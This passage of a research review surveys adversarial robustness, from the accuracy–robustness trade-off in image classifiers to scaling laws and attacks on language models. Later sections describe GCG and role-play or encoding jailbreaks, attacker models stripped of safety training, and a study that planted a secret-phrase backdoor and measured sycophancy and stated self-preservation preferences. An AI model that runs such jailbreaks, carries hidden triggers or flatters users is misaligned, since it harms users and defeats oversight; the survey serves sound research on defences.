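the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of that class, in units of $r$. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest $f_i$. An unaltered input of class $y$ has $f_y=0$, and because the classes are $2r$ apart, $f_j\ge 2$ for every other class $j$. Moving an input by less than $r$ changes its distance to anything by less than $r$, so each $f_i$ changes by less than 1. After the attack $f_y$ is still below 1 and every other $f_j$ is still above 1, which means that the answer stays the same. Mathematicians call a function like this locally Lipschitz: near the data, its value can change only at a limited rate. A fragile network lacks this property, since its output swings widely in response to a tiny change.

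Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four datasets. SVHN, which is new here, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack limit $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
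| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The classes are about three times the attack limit apart in SVHN, seven times in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36 times in Restricted ImageNet. The theorem requires a factor of two, so all four datasets meet it, except for a few very noisy images and some duplicates, such as one SVHN picture that appears under more than one label. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) measured CIFAR-10 again in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* and found the same distance between classes, 0.212.

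Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". They reject the task of Tsipras and colleagues as a model of photographs because its classes overlap. In that task, $x_1$ sometimes indicates the wrong class, and the other features follow bell curves, which extend without limit, so any value can occur in either class.

That comparison is uneven because it uses the full distribution for the artificial task but only a sample of the photographs. If somebody drew 50,000 inputs from the artificial task with 10,000 weak features and measured them in the same way, any two inputs with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 numbers, because there are so many of them. That difference is more than 60 times the 0.06 by which the adversary may change each number. The sample would therefore pass the test, even though no classifier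 for the task can be both 99% accurate and robust.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw certain conclusions from their measurements about images outside the datasets. They argue that any very similar images from different classes must be too rare to appear in the test sets. But the artificial task has a trade-off even when no such pairs appear. The measurements establish only that some classifier fits these particular images robustly, and its designer may have to know the test images in advance.

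*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) relies on the argument from human vision given earlier. That argument does not depend on a sample, so it is a better reason to expect that a robust and accurate classifier for photographs exists, though that classifier may not match the most accurate networks.

### A classifier can exist and still be out of reach

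If the right classifier exists, current training methods must be failing to find it. Yang and colleagues argue that some methods do not make the network smooth enough, and that those that do generalise badly, meaning that the network does much worse on new images than on the training images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, but none after an attack. Adversarial training made the network about 16 times smoother, but standard accuracy fell to 83.5%. Robust accuracy was about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images.

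They then added dropout, a common remedy for poor generalisation that switches off random parts of the network during training. They combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when small changes to an image alter the network's output. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. The original training method had therefore left both kinds of accuracy lower than they needed to be, but most of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained.

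*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) offers a less hopeful explanation. It proves that robust classification can require an enormous network even when the classes are well separated. One example is a flat grid of points in $d$-dimensional space, where each point is moved very slightly above or below the grid at random and labelled by the direction it moved. An ordinary classifier only has to check which side of the grid an input lies on, so a flat boundary is enough. But an adversary can easily push a point through the grid, so a robust classifier must instead store the label for each position. With 10 positions in each direction, there are $10^{d-1}$ labels to store, and the number of parameters a network needs to get most of them right grows exponentially with $d$.

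By contrast, a network needs only roughly $N\times d$ parameters to classify all $N$ training examples correctly under attack. This matches practice, where robust accuracy is high in training and low on new images. Li and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is the size of practical networks, not the training algorithms, but their theorem does not establish this for photographs. They prove only that some separated datasets are this hard, and the dataset in their proof has random labels at neighbouring positions, whereas similar pictures usually belong to the same class.

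*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that in binary classification, a robust classifier can draw nearly the same boundary between the classes as the most accurate classifier possible, if the classifiers may be complex enough. For an adversary of strength $\epsilon$, the two boundaries are at most a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ apart, or of order $\epsilon$ in more regular cases, so the gap vanishes as the adversary gets weaker. The bound limits how far the boundary moves, but the number of inputs that end up on the wrong side also depends on how many lie close to it.

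### The staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), they constructed a task where adversarial training lowers accuracy even though a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists and the model can represent it.

Nearly all the inputs are whole numbers, such as 3 or 7, and the rest are slightly above or below a whole number. The correct output is the nearest whole number, though the training labels contain some random noise. The graph of the correct rule is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. The adversary can move an input only within its step, so the staircase is both accurate and robust. A straight line through the middle of the steps is almost as accurate, because it is exactly right at the whole numbers, where nearly all the inputs are.

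With 40 training examples, ordinary training finds roughly that line, which also works for whole numbers missing from the examples. Adversarial training must produce the same output across each step represented in the examples. The model is biased toward smooth curves, and a smooth curve that must be flat in some places and climb between them is inaccurate where there are no examples. Adversarial training therefore has a larger error on ordinary inputs. With 25,000 examples, every whole number occurs in training. Adversarial training then learns the staircase and does better than ordinary training because it also gets the rare inputs beside the whole numbers right.

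Raghunathan and colleagues chose a task with a convex loss, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and the harm must come from the shortage of data. When they flattened the staircase so that the correct output was the same everywhere, the robust rule became as simple as the line, and adversarial training helped at every sample size. The robust rule for MNIST's simple digits may also be simple, which would explain why adversarial training improved accuracy on MNIST in their experiments, as it had for Goodfellow and colleagues.

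The 2020 paper uses a linear model to show how correct information can make a model worse. In a simplified version of its example, the correct output is $u$, and a model predicts $w_1u+w_2v$ from two inputs $u$ and $v$. When several pairs of weights fit the data, training picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The inputs are uncorrelated, and $v$ is usually larger, with an average square of 10 compared with 1 for $u$.

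With no data, the weights are $(0,0)$ and the average squared error is 1. One correct example, $u=v=1$ with output 1, requires the weights to add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The weight on $u$ has improved, but the weight on $v$ is now wrong, and the error rises to $1\times\tfrac14+10\times\tfrac14=2.75$. A second example with a different mix of $u$ and $v$ would determine both weights and bring the error to zero. Adversarial training adds many examples like the first, which are correct but lie only near the training images.

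CIFAR-10 shows several signs of the same problem. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary and adversarial training both reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and adversarial training did so even under attack. The network was evidently large enough to fit those images robustly, and the two methods differed only on new images. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes and found that the gap shrank as they added images. They extrapolate that it would close with enough data, which is reasonable, but CIFAR-10 has too few images to confirm it.

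### Labelling images with the fragile network

If a shortage of data causes the loss of accuracy, more images should reduce it, even without labels. In robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, an ordinary network learns from the labelled images and then labels a large number of unlabelled ones. A second network trains adversarially on both sets. The ordinary network is fragile, but it labels most unaltered images correctly, which gives the second network training targets in regions that the labelled images do not cover. In the staircase task, the straight line supplies the missing whole numbers in the same way.

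Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method removes the trade-off for linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data. The resulting predictor is at least as accurate on ordinary inputs as the ordinary predictor that supplied the labels, and attacks do not increase its error. They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled photographs and an attack limit of 8/255.

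| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training alone lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points. Robust self-training cuts that loss to 3.4 points, a reduction of a little over half. For TRADES, it cuts the loss by about half, from 11.2 points to 5.5. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the extra photographs also help an ordinary network. Compared with an ordinary network trained on the same photographs, the remaining losses are 4.6 and 6.7 points, reductions of about 40%. Robust accuracy also rose, by 12.7 points for adversarial training and 7.7 for TRADES.

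The labels were essential. One method used the same photographs without labels, training the network only to keep its predictions consistent under attack. Its standard accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of adversarial training without the photographs.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how the attack changes the images. When the attack rotated and shifted them instead of changing pixel values, robust training did not reduce accuracy even without extra data (95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training), and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. When the pixel changes were small enough, robust self-training was more accurate than ordinary training at every sample size.

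### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests all its robust networks with AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, and sometimes adds attacks designed for a particular defence. Its entries show how much the field has progressed since Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 results from April 2026, with the limit of 8/255. The last row is instead from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

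| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues introduced it | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS, a robust and an ordinary network combined | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Large vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The vision transformer, a network design first developed for language processing, is more accurate than the leaderboard's ordinary network and also withstands three quarters of attacks. Wu and colleagues trained it with TRADES on a mixture of real photographs and 50 million pictures made by an image generator. In a test with a smaller transformer, training on the real photographs alone gave 77.2% standard accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, the added data raised both by about 17 points, to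 94.4% and 73.8%, as the staircase account would predict. The next section uses scaling laws to examine how far this can continue.

MixedNUTS allows a rough comparison with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. On RobustBench, a robust network of the design it uses scores 93.25% standard accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy by itself. Adding the ordinary network raised standard accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 point. In the theorem's artificial task with $p=0.95$, each point of standard accuracy beyond 95% lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points. If a similar ceiling applies to photographs at this attack strength, these networks do not seem to have reached it.

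Bunzel is less impressed by such progress, because papers on robustness seldom compare their networks with good ordinary ones. He matched the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Only two robust networks beat their counterparts, each by 0.4 points. These averages include networks from as early as 2018, and the gap has narrowed since. But the best ordinary network for CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, so even the large vision transformer is 3.7 points behind. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's standard accuracy is 82.5%, compared with 96.1% for the best ordinary network, and its robust accuracy is 44.1%.

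Part of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the training procedure. *Robust Alignment* (2026) changes the adversarial training procedure and reports higher standard and robust accuracy than the usual version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with dropout. But the largest gains came from adding half a million photographs or 50 million generated images, and from training larger networks for longer. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and says unlabelled data has made better combinations of accuracy and robustness possible.

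Of the three readings, the image evidence therefore favours limited resources, with a smaller contribution from the training recipe. The loss of accuracy shrinks when researchers add data and keep the adversary equally strong. This is stronger evidence than the rise in both ordinary and robust accuracy since 2018, which could have happened even with an inherent trade-off if the early networks were far below the limit. An inherent loss of a few points on CIFAR-10 remains possible, because no robust network has matched the accuracy of the best ordinary one. The trade-off is certainly inherent when the perturbation set lets an attacker turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, because no amount of data will produce a classifier that is right about both.

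## Do more data and larger models make robustness easier or harder?

More images and larger networks produced the largest gains in robustness on CIFAR-10. How far that can continue depends on how much more data and how many more parameters a model needs to be robust than to be only accurate. Theorists have proved lower bounds for both. Other researchers have measured how robustness changes with scale, first in image classifiers and more recently in language models.

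### How many examples robustness takes

Even in a task where accuracy and robustness do not conflict, a classifier can need far more examples to become robust, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their task, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a list of $d$ numbers scattered around a centre $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other:

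$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\;s^2 I).$$

The centre $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1. The spread $s$ of each number can be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$, in which case any single number is almost useless for predicting the label.

One training example is still enough for 99% standard accuracy. The classifier uses the example as its weights, with all signs reversed if the example's label is $-1$. It multiplies each number in a new input by the matching weight, adds up the products and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Each weight is the matching entry of $\mu$ plus a large random error, but the errors mostly cancel when many products are added.

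An adversary prevents the random errors in the weights from cancelling. It uses the sign of each weight to move the corresponding input number in the harmful direction, so the damage depends on the total size of the weights, which the random errors make large. Suppose the input has a million numbers, the entries of $\mu$ are all $+1$ or $-1$, and $s$ is 16. A classifier built from one example is right more than 99.9% of the time on ordinary inputs, but its accuracy falls to practically zero if an adversary may change each number by 0.25. Averaging 16 examples makes the random errors in the weights four times smaller and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

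For an attack limit $\epsilon$ of up to one quarter, on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough to train a robust classifier. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing under attack. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the extra data that robustness requires therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, whatever the training method. A classifier that uses the exact value of $\mu$ is both accurate and robust, so a classifier can become accurate with few examples and robust with more.

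The size of the difference also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every number is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But an adversary who changes each number by less than 1 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that first rounds every number back to $+1$ or $-1$ therefore undoes the attack and needs only one example to become robust. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed to become robust on MNIST.

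No such shortcut exists for ordinary colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found the gap described earlier between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. On SVHN, they found that as training data increased, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### How many parameters it takes

A robust model must not change its output abruptly when its input changes slightly. The Lipschitz constant measures this. For a function $f$, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

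$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs, so it is the steepest rate at which the output can change.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot keep this rate low if they fit their training data too closely. Take a model with $P$ parameters and $n$ training points, each with $d$ numbers and a label that contains some random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the model's average squared error on the training labels is at most $\sigma^2-\gamma$, then with high probability

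$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;C\,\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

where $C$ stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. An error below $\sigma^2$ means that the model has memorised part of the noise.

The proof assumes that the high-dimensional inputs have a property called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all of them. Such a function is unlikely to match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $P$ parameters can represent roughly $e^P$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{P-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $P$ is at least around $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

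For example, suppose a dataset has a million noisy points with 100 numbers each. Ignoring constant factors in the bound, a model with a million parameters could in principle fit them, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least about $\sqrt{100}=10$. With 100 million parameters, this minimum falls to about 1. If the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 10 can switch from $-1$ to $+1$ within a distance of 0.2, while a function with a constant of 1 can do so only across the full width of the ball, a distance of 2.

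The law holds under these conditions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of sources that do. Gaussian clouds and uniform distributions on spheres qualify.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise justifies. Without noise, a small model might contain a smooth function that is exactly right.
- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and no parameter is enormous. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail without this limit once a network has three layers.

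Because of the second condition, a developer who stops training when the error reaches the noise level does not need the extra parameters. For example, Nakkiran's network for black and white images was robust until it memorised the wrong labels. But the law still applies to a large network that has been compressed into a small one.

About $nd$ parameters are also enough for a smooth fit to exist, because a model that size can store every training point and interpolate between them. So the obstacle in this setting is a shortage of parameters, which makes it resource-limited. But training may still fail to find the smooth fit.

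In a discussion they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The law gives between one and ten million parameters if the images vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways (their effective dimension). For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion, so perhaps nobody had yet built a large enough network. But the estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension of photographs, which Bubeck and Sellke simply assumed to be a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the size of the images.

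### When more data hurts

In the formula, $n$ is in the numerator, so adding noisy data to a model of fixed size raises the minimum Lipschitz constant. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that more data makes robustness possible. Their classifier averages the examples, so the noise cancels, whereas the law applies to a model that memorises the noise in each example.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assumed only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Under this weaker assumption, the limit weakens to order $\sqrt{n/P}$, without the factor $d$, so a model with about as many parameters as examples might be enough to fit them robustly. They note that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. That is far fewer parameters than the original law would require if each pixel value counted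 as a dimension.

Wu, Huang and Zhang also proved a second limit, of order $n^{1/d}$, that applies however many parameters the model has. As more points fill a bounded region, nearest neighbours get closer together. A model that memorises their differing noise then has to change its output over ever shorter distances, and with enough data, no smooth function can do so. They therefore suggest that when a dataset is too large for its dimension, using less of it may improve robustness.

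Ruling out every smooth fit would take an enormous amount of data, because $n$ must grow faster than exponentially in $d$. ImageNet has about 14 million images and, by one estimate that Bubeck and Sellke cite, an effective dimension of about 40, so $n^{1/d}$ is only about 1.5. Wu, Huang and Zhang's paper also shows that for some distributions a learner needs exponentially many examples to find a smooth and accurate function. The result about smooth fits is therefore a reason to avoid memorising noise, but gives little reason to collect less data in practice.

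Both laws concern how steeply a model changes when it fits its training data, while robust accuracy concerns new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derived one connection. Let $\widehat R$ be a model's ordinary squared error on the training data, and let an adversary move each input by a distance of at most $\rho$. The output can then change by at most $L\rho$, so the training error under attack is at most $(\sqrt{\widehat R}+L\rho)^2$. On new data no model can have an average error below $\sigma^2$, because the noise there is unpredictable. The error under attack must therefore be higher on new data than on the training data by at least

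$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\widehat R}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

If the noise variance is 0.25, the training error is 0.04 and $L\rho$ is 0.1, the difference is at least $0.25-0.09=0.16$. A smooth model that has memorised noise will therefore look much more robust on its training data than it is. More and colleagues use this bound to recover the limit of order $n^{1/d}$ for all smooth functions together. For functions with a small error, the limit also depends on how far the adversary can move an input. Both are limits on steepness, so experiments are needed to measure how much robust accuracy a larger network gains.

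### What scaling achieves on photographs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, covering 233 combinations of network and dataset. Their experiments used more than $10^{22}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For perfectly realistic images, the loss under attack followed a formula of the form

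$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, remains however large they become.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the network and the dataset. If the images are good, the two should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder had used too large a network on too few images. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about a point higher than the record. A larger one, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7%, the top leaderboard result given earlier.

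Robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90% even with unlimited compute. To find out why, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. If people also recognised every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. With those images removed, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%.

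Three people from the same laboratory are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. An attack limit of 8/255 allows some changes that make the original label wrong, and scaling cannot help with those. About ten points of the missing robust accuracy thus seem to be inherent in the benchmark. The other 16 or so, which separate the network from human performance, come from limited resources, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. That is roughly a billion times what their best network needed, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. They conclude that further progress requires better training algorithms and network designs. The vision transformer described earlier, which has a different design, has since raised robust accuracy to 75.0%.

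Scale helps more against image alterations that nobody has optimised to fool a particular network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They covered photographs with geometric patterns, added noise to them, or replaced them with drawings of the same objects. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects. Data quality mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of the one used for some models that were nearly as robust.

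### Language models of different sizes

Language models come in families of different sizes that one developer trains in much the same way, so researchers can study the effect of size with fewer other differences. The largest such study of robustness is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025). It covers ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

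Howe and colleagues mostly turned these models into classifiers so that it would be clear whether an attack had worked. The six tasks included recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and judging which of two answers is less harmful. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly. The strongest attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text, then uses the model's gradients to find replacements for individual tokens that make a wrong answer more likely.

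Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that asked which of two words was longer. The differences between sizes were generally smaller for Qwen2.5. Even small models had high standard accuracy on most of these tasks, so larger ones had little room to improve, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether accuracy itself makes a model less robust.

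Reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training, show the same irregularity. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that insert a sentence worked better the larger the model was.

Adversarial training made the classifiers more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or rose, so these models showed little sign of the trade-off found in image classifiers.

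Larger models needed fewer training rounds to become robust, but more compute overall because each round used more. They were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training against strings at the end of a text, large models resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

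Attackers can also use more compute. For every size of model, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more compute to keep the success rate at 2%, but less than twice as much. The attacker therefore gained if both sides doubled their compute. This advantage was smaller against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it, though this extrapolates beyond every model they tested.

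### What it costs to defend a larger model

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published data from these experiments to estimate how the cost of defence grows. He registered his method before looking at the results. For each Pythia model of up to 2.6 billion parameters, he found the compute that adversarial training needed to bring GCG's success rate on the spam task below 10% while standard accuracy stayed within two points of its starting value. Every model reached that goal. The compute grew as

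$$P^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger thus needs about four times as much compute for its defence. Ordinary training on the same text takes ten times as much, so the defence takes up a shrinking share of the total, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

One weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. Small models went through up to 60 rounds and the largest only five, which probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do and made the exponent look too low. Among the four smallest models, which had the same recipe, the estimate is 0.25, but its interval runs from $-0.37$ to 0.87. The choice of defence matters even more. When the models trained against random strings instead of GCG, no model of any size reached the goal.

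In a second study, Canale applied the same recipe to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how much training was needed to correct several kinds of bad behaviour. The compute needed to correct stated preferences for power, wealth or self-preservation grew as $P^{0.48}$, again more slowly than model size. It grew faster among the larger models, and at 72 billion parameters the compute needed may be rising in proportion to size.

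Before any corrective training, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, rose with model size from 61% of answers to 96%. The number of training examples needed to correct it did not clearly increase, so a behaviour can get worse with scale without becoming harder to remove. This does not hold for behaviour the trainer does not know about. Canale taught some models to give a hostile answer whenever a secret phrase appeared. Training on at most 256 safety examples, half of them containing the phrase, removed this habit at every size, but training on 4,096 examples without the phrase failed at four of the five sizes.

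### Jailbreaks and scale

Classifiers do not refuse requests, so the closest evidence on safety comes from chat models. Howe and colleagues tested the GCG attack on harmful questions that Qwen2.5 chat models had initially refused, and found that it succeeded less often on larger models. These models had received safety training, and the researchers think larger models learn from it more efficiently.

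The benefit depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute an attacker uses before half of a set of harmful requests succeed. It compared GCG with a less compute-intensive attack that wraps the request in templates, such as a role-play or an encoded message.

| Qwen2.5 model | Compute for 50% success, GCG | Success within ten steps, GCG | Compute for 50% success, templates | Success within ten steps, templates |
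|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The compute needed for GCG, measured in trillions of FLOPs per request, rises twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Most of that increase comes from running a bigger model, because the attack runs the target more than a hundred times at each step and the largest model is about 15 times bigger. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the largest model is more robust to this attack. Against templates, it is hardly more robust than the smallest model. An attacker will choose the method that needs less compute, so a model's weakest point matters more than its average robustness across attacks.

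The attacker's ability also matters when a language model writes the jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, after removing the attackers' safety training so they would cooperate. Ability was measured with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. More able models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more able than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their ability would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

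On this evidence, a person with fixed skills will find each new generation of models harder to jailbreak, while a model already in use becomes easier to jailbreak as new attackers appear. However, the target models differ in safety training as well as ability, so the comparison does not show that ability alone protects them.

Theoretical work also suggests that size helps. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyses simplified models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. For the same loss of ordinary accuracy, increasing capacity reduced error under attack more than the existing defences tested, but required more computation per answer. The theory covers only linear models, and the paper describes its test on language data as a stress test, not a validation.

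### If reasoning improves through scale

If models reason better because they are larger and trained on more data, none of these results implies that they must become less safe. A larger network can fit the same data more smoothly, and larger language models learn from fewer adversarial examples. If the resource-limited reading is right and a developer trains several sizes of a model on the same mixture of reasoning and safety data, the loss of safety should stay the same or shrink as size increases. A loss that grew steadily with size would be evidence against that reading.

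The results do predict safety problems if developers don't increase safety training enough as models improve. Accuracy can require far less data than robustness, so a model may learn to solve hard problems long before it reliably recognises a disguised harmful request. If Canale's exponent for spam classifiers applied here, a developer who made a model ten times larger would need about four times as much compute for adversarial training. A constant share of the compute budget would be more than enough, but a constant amount would leave the larger model less well defended.

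Many reasoning models, however, differ from the chat models they came from only in training, not in size, so they have no extra parameters to offset any effect of that training on refusals. Longer thinking is another form of scale, but it does not automatically help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute improves robustness substantially only if training has enabled the model to apply its security rules to attacked inputs.

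## What would have to hold for the theory to cover reasoning models?

Nothing about scale forces a model that reasons better to refuse less. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is a stronger candidate for such a law, because it holds for models of any size and with any amount of data. But it covers a task only under four conditions:

- Standard accuracy and robust accuracy concern the same task, with the same kinds of input and the same right answers.
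- The best robust feature is imperfect, so $p$ is below 1.
- The adversary can reverse the features that supply the rest of the accuracy.
- The alterations leave the right answer unchanged.

The artificial task was built to meet all four conditions. When researchers compare a reasoning model's mathematics scores with its refusal rates, they are measuring two different tasks, so the single-task condition fails. The theorem may apply to the narrower decision of whether to refuse a request, depending on what the request is and how the attacker disguises it.

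### Mathematics and refusal are separate tasks

The proof relies on attacked inputs that look exactly like ordinary inputs with the opposite label. A competition algebra problem and a disguised request for a weapon do not look the same, and a model can solve one and refuse the other. The theorem's limit on accuracy therefore does not apply to improvements in algebra.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give this point a formal version. They consider a developer who trains a model on new task data while also penalising poor performance on a set of safety examples, with a penalty of weight $\lambda$. Let $G_f$ be the capability gap, the amount by which the model's loss on the task exceeds the lowest possible loss. Then

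$$G_f\;\le\;\lambda\sum_{x\ \text{in both datasets}} \hat D(x)\; D_{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum runs only over prompts $x$ that can occur in both datasets. $\hat D(x)$ is the frequency of the prompt in the safety data, and the last factor measures how much the safety answers $\hat\mu(x)$ differ from the task answers $\mu_f(x)$. If the datasets share no prompts, or contain the same answers to the prompts they share, the bound is zero and the safety examples do not reduce capability. The proof assumes that the model can represent all the desired answers and that training finds the best solution, so real training may do worse.

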